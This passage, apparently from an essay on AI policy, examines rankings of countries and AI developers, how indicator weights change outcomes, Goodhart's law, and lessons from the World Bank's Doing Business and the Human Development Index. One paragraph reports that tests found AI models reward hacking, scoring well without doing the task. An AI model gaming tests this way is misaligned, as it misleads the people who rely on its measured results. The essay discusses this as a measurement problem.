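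The AI and Democratic Values Index provides useful information, but it has the same limitation, because a government can earn credit for signing non-binding principles. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, covered 80 countries in the 2025 edition. For each country, the Center asks about a dozen questions, such as whether the country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles and whether an independent body oversees AI. Canada and South Korea have been in the top group in several editions.

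For companies, the most prominent ranking is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much each should count. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

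One of the six areas, "Current Harms", comes closest to measuring outcomes because it includes a record of serious incidents. But it relies heavily on safety tests, which measure outputs, and the institute acknowledges that the area probably understates the harm. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

Two of the indicators are harder to defend because a company can improve its record on them by cooperating or agreeing with the people who publish the ranking. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute organised against building superintelligence.

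Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can modify. It has an obvious interest in making this objection, but it has a point about some indicators. One is whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once customers have their own copy. But that may be a danger of open models rather than a flaw in the index.

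None of the 37 indicators concerns the people who label data. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates how companies treat such workers. It awards up to ten points for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and it interviews workers as well as managers. In its first AI rating, in 2023, Fairwork gave five points to Sama, the company that had labelled violent text for OpenAI. Fairwork's rating is the closest of all these to a measure of outcomes, because it checks what workers earn and what happens to them, but rating each company takes a lot of work.

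Many rankings count laws and promises, which researchers can find online, partly because data on outcomes is scarce. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that no standardised data exists for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

### How weights decide the winner

Even with perfect data, somebody has to decide how much each indicator counts. The table shows the scores of France and the United States on three of Oxford Insights' pillars. "Resilience" means how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental problems that AI brings. The last two columns are calculated from these scores and are not part of the index.

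| | AI infrastructure | Governance | Resilience | Average, equal weights | Average, infrastructure counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 76.27 | 90.00 | 88.63 | 84.97 | 82.79 |
| **United States** | 91.77 | 82.50 | 78.28 | 84.18 | 86.08 |

France scores higher than the United States when the three pillars count equally. If infrastructure counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the United States scores higher, though nothing about either country has changed. The order changes when infrastructure's share passes about 37%, only slightly more than the third it has under equal weights. Someone who believes that AI competition is mainly about compute will choose weights that favour the United States, and the result will then seem to confirm the belief.

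Stanford HAI lets users of its *Global Vibrancy Tool* change the weights and explains that the defaults reflect its own team's judgement. That is more honest than publishing a single official ranking, but it also lets every government look for the weights that favour it. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Britain, for example, scores higher than Japan on all three pillars in the table, so no weighting could put Japan ahead. A careful publisher could report results like this with confidence and treat the rest as close calls.

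### What happens when a score starts to matter

A score can become less accurate once people have a reason to improve it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The usual version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

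National AI strategies show how this could happen. At first, only governments that take AI seriously write one, so having a strategy is a good sign of commitment. If a strategy also improves a country's ranking, governments with no budget for AI will write one too, and having one is no longer much evidence of commitment. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa promise in their strategies to monitor AI's risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Rankings may have had nothing to do with those promises, but the gap shows that a strategy can promise monitoring without explaining in detail how the risks will be assessed.

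AI developers have the same problem with their own systems. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested leading models and found reward hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a different problem in 1991. When people have several tasks and only some are measured, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity or kindness, which the tests don't measure. This can happen even when the test results are genuine.

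Suppose a developer has five people testing its models and five checking how its contractors treat data labellers. Each group's benefit to the public is the square root of its size, so each extra person adds less than the last. The total benefit is 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47, after rounding. Then a ranking appears that counts only model testing, and the developer moves four of the contractor checkers to testing. The benefit from testing rises to 3, which raises the developer's score by about a third. But the one person still checking contractors provides a benefit of 1, so the total falls to 4.

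The AI Safety Index covers testing but not labellers, so it could lead companies to neglect labellers, though there is no evidence that it has. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak rewards, or none, can be better than strong ones when important work is hard to measure. The danger is smaller if the measured work also helps with the unmeasured work. For example, a good system for recording complaints might serve both users and labellers.

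### Two earlier attempts

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show how much a ranking can influence governments. From 2003, the Bank measured how easily a small company could register, get permits and pay its taxes in each country, and it soon began ranking the countries. Georgia rose from 112th to 37th in one year after a series of reforms. India's prime minister made reaching the top 50 a national goal, and India climbed from 142nd in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. The political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2019 that governments responded to being ranked publicly, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their rank.

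But the Bank also gave better marks to countries where companies could dismiss workers more easily. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected, and the Bank later dropped this indicator from the ranking. Until then, a government could improve its rank by weakening protections for workers, which can start a race to the bottom.

Many reforms may also have changed less than the scores suggested. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the Bank's figures with what companies reported and found almost no relationship. The Bank measured what the law required of a standard company, while real companies often got permits much faster or slower, depending on whom they dealt with. In India the Bank looked only at Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could improve its rank without helping businesses anywhere else.

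In 2020 the World Bank found irregularities in its Doing Business data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. A law firm it hired reported in September 2021 that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 ranking while the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. China came 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her. The Bank ended the ranking the day the law firm's report came out. The Bank had been ranking the governments that owned it, and had also sold some of them advice on reforms that would raise their scores.

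The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Index at the UN Development Programme in 1990, with help from Amartya Sen. They wanted governments to stop judging progress by income alone. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Sri Lanka and Costa Rica ranked much higher on it than on income, while some oil-rich states ranked much lower.

There is less evidence that the index changed policy. Around 2000, Brazil's federal government used a municipal version to choose poor places for extra social spending, and several Indian states published their own human development reports. Officials used the numbers, but this doesn't show that people lived longer or learned more as a result. No study seems to link the index to national reforms as convincingly as Doshi and his co-authors linked Doing Business to them.

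One reason may be how quickly each score can change. A government can shorten the legal procedure for registering a company within months and see its rank rise the next year. It can't raise life expectancy by decree, and the minister who builds the clinics will probably have left office by the time the figures improve. Anyone designing a score for AI faces the same choice between quick and slow indicators. Governments will respond fastest to indicators they can improve just by changing a rule, but we learn the least about people's lives from those.

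### What a defensible score needs

Scorekeepers first need data that the competitors don't control. For companies, this means tests by outsiders and interviews with workers. For countries, it could mean asking a random sample of patients or job applicants what happened to them. Testers should also keep some tests secret and change them often. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the cars on the road.

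Independence is a matter of degree. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and it has developed new tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's open models were among the worst performers, so there is no sign of favouritism, but readers should know about both connections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A regulator could make those auditors more independent by assigning them itself and funding them through a fee on all developers.

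A score also needs minimums, because averages let competitors make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. In the 2024 Oxford Insights index, the final score was an average of averages, as UCLA's *Data Critique* explains, so good data centres could offset bad government. The AI Safety Index also averages its six areas, and Anthropic kept its C+ and first place after giving up its promise to pause.

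The Human Development Index offers a partial remedy. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for income and 0.3 for schooling, and another scores 0.7 for all three. Both average 0.7. Since 2010 the index has multiplied the three scores and taken the cube root, which leaves the even country at 0.7 but lowers the uneven one to 0.62. The uneven country can still make up the lost points with more income. That is unacceptable if the low score stands for a violation of rights, because rights are limits on how a government may pursue its goals. A strict minimum would fail the country whatever its other scores. Fairwork applies a similar rule on a small scale, where a company can't get the point for a living wage until it has the point for the minimum wage.

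Finally, the result must have consequences. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency founded in 2004, combined all three features. Under the rules it used from 2012, a poor country generally had to pass at least half of 20 indicators from outside bodies such as Freedom House to qualify for a large grant. A country that failed on corruption couldn't make up for it on other indicators. An early study by Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found some evidence that countries with a chance of a grant improved their indicators faster after the scheme began.

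Governments and lenders could do the same with AI. A health ministry could buy only from developers whose contractors meet a minimum standard for data workers. A development bank could refuse to finance a welfare office's AI system until independent testers had checked it for discrimination. The condition should apply only to that system, not to all the country's borrowing. Otherwise, patients could lose a clinic because of something the police did. For dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress that would let a regulator evaluate advanced AI and block a release. The bills would impose a heavy consequence for a bad test result, but they wouldn't reward a developer for improving wages or schooling.

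Larger consequences also give competitors more reason to cheat, so a publisher should increase them only as its data improve. A narrow comparison would be a sensible start. Suppose a health ministry wants to compare AI systems that help clinicians make diagnoses. It could first exclude any system that uses patients' records without permission or makes far more mistakes for one group of patients than for others. It could then introduce the remaining systems in randomly chosen clinics, compare how patients fare there and in other clinics, and give the largest contract to the developer whose patients do best. A developer could still try to cheat, but it would have to distort patients' medical records as well as deceive the ministry.

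A score for a whole country or a frontier developer is much harder to design, because so many things besides its own effort affect the outcome. Rivals have little reason to try if luck affects the score more than effort does.
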